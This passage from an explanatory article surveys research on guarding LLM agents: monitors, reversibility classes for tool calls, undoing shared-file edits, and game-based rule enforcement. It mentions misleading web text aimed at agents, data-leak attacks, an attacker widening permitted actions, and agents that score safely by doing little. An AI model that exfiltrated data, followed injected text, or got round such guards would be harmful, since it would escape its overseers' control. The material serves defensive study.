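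In the third test, the agent can only advise a driver, played by another language model. One version of the driver deliberately chooses a different action unless the advice sounds urgent. The agent's instructions include the correct action, so the test measures how well the agent persuades the driver.

| Driver | Success without advice | Success with ReGuard as filter | Steps with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
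| Ordinary | 44.9% | 64.2% | 62.1% |
| Listens only to urgent advice | 26.4% | 41.6% | 72.4% |

### What a forced return would need

The equation for V averages over outcomes, which is its clearest difference from a game. Suppose an action leads to a state of value 3 nine times out of ten and to failure, with value −1, one time in ten. The average is 2.6, so the monitor accepts the action. An opponent who could choose the outcome would make it fail every time. In a footnote, Pandya and colleagues note that one latent state may correspond to several world states, as with belief sets, and that requiring all of them to be safe leads to the worst-case value function. They use a single estimate instead.

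In the driving test the car's motion has no randomness, so averaging does no harm. The learned monitor still too often classified unsafe actions as safe. It correctly classified 99 per cent of the actions after which its fallback policy could keep the car safe, but only 56 per cent of those after which it could not. Its computed safe set therefore includes states from which the fallback fails, so it is not an inner approximation. The paper offers no formal guarantee, but suggests that statistical tests could certify a guardrail after training.

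The value function also measures only whether the agent avoids failure, and an agent can often avoid failure while achieving nothing, like the train that never requests to cross. For driving, the team posed the task as a reach-avoid problem with the end of the track as the target, so the method can include a home set.

A guarantee against an opponent requires a limit on what the opponent can do. If a driver can ignore all advice, no advice can force a safe return. The adviser has a winning strategy only under an assumption such as "the driver obeys an urgent warning within one second". For a shopping agent, the designer would have to decide whether sellers can change prices before checkout and whether a page may contain text written to mislead the agent.

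It also needs a model of the world that includes all of those moves. A few equations describe the simulated car, but nobody has such equations for the web, and Pandya and colleagues name the lack of reliable simulators as a limitation. Language models can predict the consequences of actions instead, but Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, found such predictions unreliable, especially several steps ahead. In their tests of Qwen3.5-27B on office-style tasks, a guard that blocked actions with predicted violations raised the safety score from 76.8 to 85.1 out of 100. Merely letting the agent consult the predictions lowered the score to 73.4. Inverting every prediction before it reached the guard produced a safety score of 90.1, but task completion dropped to 13.7. An agent that gets almost nothing done breaks few rules, so a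 high safety score alone does not show that the predictions were accurate.

Solving a game by the methods used for the train requires an explicit, finite model. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, proposes that agents learn such models together with a measure of how far each part can be trusted. In his example, a delivery robot finds a shortcut that its model predicts is safe, because the robot has never seen the forklifts that drive there. A verifier that tracks where the model lacks data would mark the route as uncertified. The paper sets out a research programme and reports no experiments.

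Finally, the home set must describe outcomes. The failure margin of Pandya and colleagues does this by measuring metres and dollars, but the agent still has to infer these quantities from text. If a page shows a total of $48 and adds $6 for shipping at the end, the first total may fit a budget that the final bill exceeds. Restoring an agent's own text can mislead in the same way. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that developers can always roll back an agent's context by deleting part of it, but can only partly roll back the agent's effects on the world.

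### Which actions can be undone

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts the actions of software agents into five classes. The last column describes each class in the terms of the game.

| Class | Condition | Who can bring the system home |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | nothing outside the agent changes | nobody needs to |
| R1, restorable | the agent can put the exact earlier state back | the agent alone |
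| R2, compensable | a known further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at limited cost | the agent alone, if home includes the equivalent |
| R3, hard to recover | recovery takes a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | the agent with help, at best |
| R4, irreversible | for example, outsiders have received confidential text | nobody |

R1 requires that someone has recorded the earlier state in full, that the agent has the authority to restore it without another person's help, and that no outsider has seen or acted on the change. R3 is like the hotel key at the front desk.

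The two researchers used AI to help draft labels for 536 tools that agents can call. Of the 203 tools that change anything, they put 115 in R4. Sufi then rated 148 tools, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions. He agreed with the draft on only 75 and chose a higher class for 67. Many differences came from assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it, which depends on the environment rather than the tool.

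They also applied the classes to recorded runs of agents, some of them under attack. Their guard requires a person's approval for any action in class R2 or above. Once an agent has read data, the guard also treats any call that could send data out as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list. The guard would have stopped the harmful action in all 29 successful attacks where they could trace the attack to such an action, while a simple rule requiring approval for every write would have stopped 18. The guard needed only nine more approvals in 1,209 harmless runs. It would have stopped the other eleven attacks only because it treats fetching a web page as a possible leak.

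### A restored file and a colleague's edit

Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways for an agent to undo a mistaken edit to a shared file when it has kept a copy of the earlier version. Each method's result was the same on all four test files.

| After the agent's edit | Restore the copy | Restore only if the file is unchanged | Merge the versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edits the file | file restored | file restored | file restored |
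| A colleague edits another paragraph | colleague's work lost | no change, a person must decide | agent's edit removed, colleague's kept |
| A colleague edits the same line | colleague's work lost | no change, a person must decide | no change, a person must decide |

If only the agent writes to the file, restoring the saved copy always works. When a colleague also writes to it, the undo becomes a game in which home is "the agent's edit is gone and all later work is intact", so the correct contents of the file change whenever the colleague saves something. A test that only compares the file with the saved copy would count all three entries in the first column as successes.

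An agent that doesn't check the file is like the robot with two identical rooms. Restoring the copy is right unless somebody has edited the file, in which case it destroys their work. Checking first corresponds to the "look" action, but the colleague may save between the check and the restoration. Waghmare and Sufi let the edits happen one after another and did not test such races. The agent can prevent a race by locking the file, which takes away the colleague's move, or by using a command that checks and writes in a single step. In a database test, Waghmare and Sufi used a command that reversed a change only where the agent's value was still in place, and later changes to the same row survived.

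Even a perfect check does not give the agent forced return. If the colleague has edited the same line, merging stops and waits for a person, so the agent can avoid doing more damage but needs help to return to the earlier state. Ordinary undo commands may not even stop. In the version-control system Git, the usual way to undo a commit is to move the branch back by one commit. When a colleague had added a commit in the meantime, this removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place.

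When all the writers are agents, a designer can restrict their moves in advance. In *CoAgent* (2026), every tool saves what it would need to reverse its action before it acts. Tools with irreversible effects, such as payments, must wait until all agents earlier in a fixed order have committed their work, meaning the system will no longer undo that work.

### When stopping is the right move

An agent that fails halfway through a task also has to choose where to resume. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, distinguish saved states from states that are fit for reuse. Suppose version A of a document passes its checks, the agent saves a later version B that fails them, and then a tool breaks down. Restoring the newest version would bring back B. Zhang and Liu want the system to select both a supported state and a permitted next action, or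 to stop.

In a test with 20 pairs of such documents, a rule that restores the newest version chose B every time, and the researchers' rule chose A every time. A language model then repaired each restored file, and all 40 final documents were valid, so the final result did not reveal which runs had started from a rejected version. The researchers built the cases to separate the two rules and supplied the checks, so the scores show only that the program follows its rule.

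In another test of 36 runs, the system correctly decided that the agent should continue in 12 and stop in 24. In some of the runs that required stopping, a saved state was still valid, but it was unclear whether an earlier action had taken effect. If a payment request times out, for instance, the belief set contains "paid" and "not paid", and trying again could charge the customer twice. Stopping is safe here because the account doesn't get worse while the agent waits, whereas a moving car's position can. Zhang and Liu count a justified stop as correct recovery behaviour, but under forced return it counts only if home includes "paused, waiting for a person".

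Their last test let an attacker replace part of the agent's software and so widen the list of permitted actions. The system detected this only when the caller had kept its own copy of the list from before the run. By the time it did, the forbidden action had already happened, and nothing reversed it. Such a check can reject a run afterwards, but it doesn't stop the opponent's move.

### A path back or a strategy

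*Towards Safe World Models*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), defines recoverability as the existence of a "feasible and timely path" from a degraded state to an acceptable one. "Timely" adds a deadline, which none of the four formulas in the first section has. But a path exists if even one favourable course of events leads back, so the definition describes cooperative return. For example, a file that a colleague keeps editing counts as recoverable because the colleague might stop.

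*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the game setting by building a game from a company's written manual. A travel manual might require the agent to check the distance before booking and forbid flights under 500 kilometres. A language model translates such rules into temporal logic, and an algorithm turns them into a finite game in which the agent chooses tool calls and the environment chooses their results. During the task, the system blocks calls that would break the rules or make a violation unavoidable, and suggests calls that lead towards completion. Until it reaches a limit on the number of calls, the agent may not declare the task finished while it has an unmet obligation, so it cannot satisfy the manual by doing nothing.

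The advice matters because agents blocked without it often repeat the same call. On a set of banking tasks, the share that Llama 3.1 completed correctly in all five attempts rose from 0 to 76 per cent, and the share for the stronger Qwen3.6 rose from 82 to 90 per cent.

Anand and colleagues define a tool call as safe if it leaves some way to finish the task within the rules. As with the factory's supervisor, this is cooperative return, because an airline could reject every booking. Requiring forced return would block the task from the start, unless the model included the assumption that the airline eventually accepts a booking.

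The game also depends on an accurate translation of the manual and the tool results. *LEANGUARD* (2026) has a machine-checkable proof that its program for admitting tool calls follows its temporal-logic rules, but such a proof cannot show that the rules match the manual. MENTOR does not guarantee that its translation of the manual is correct, and it uses a second language model to interpret written tool results while the agent works. If that model wrongly labels a 400-kilometre trip as long, the system follows the wrong branch of the game and allows a flight that the manual forbids.
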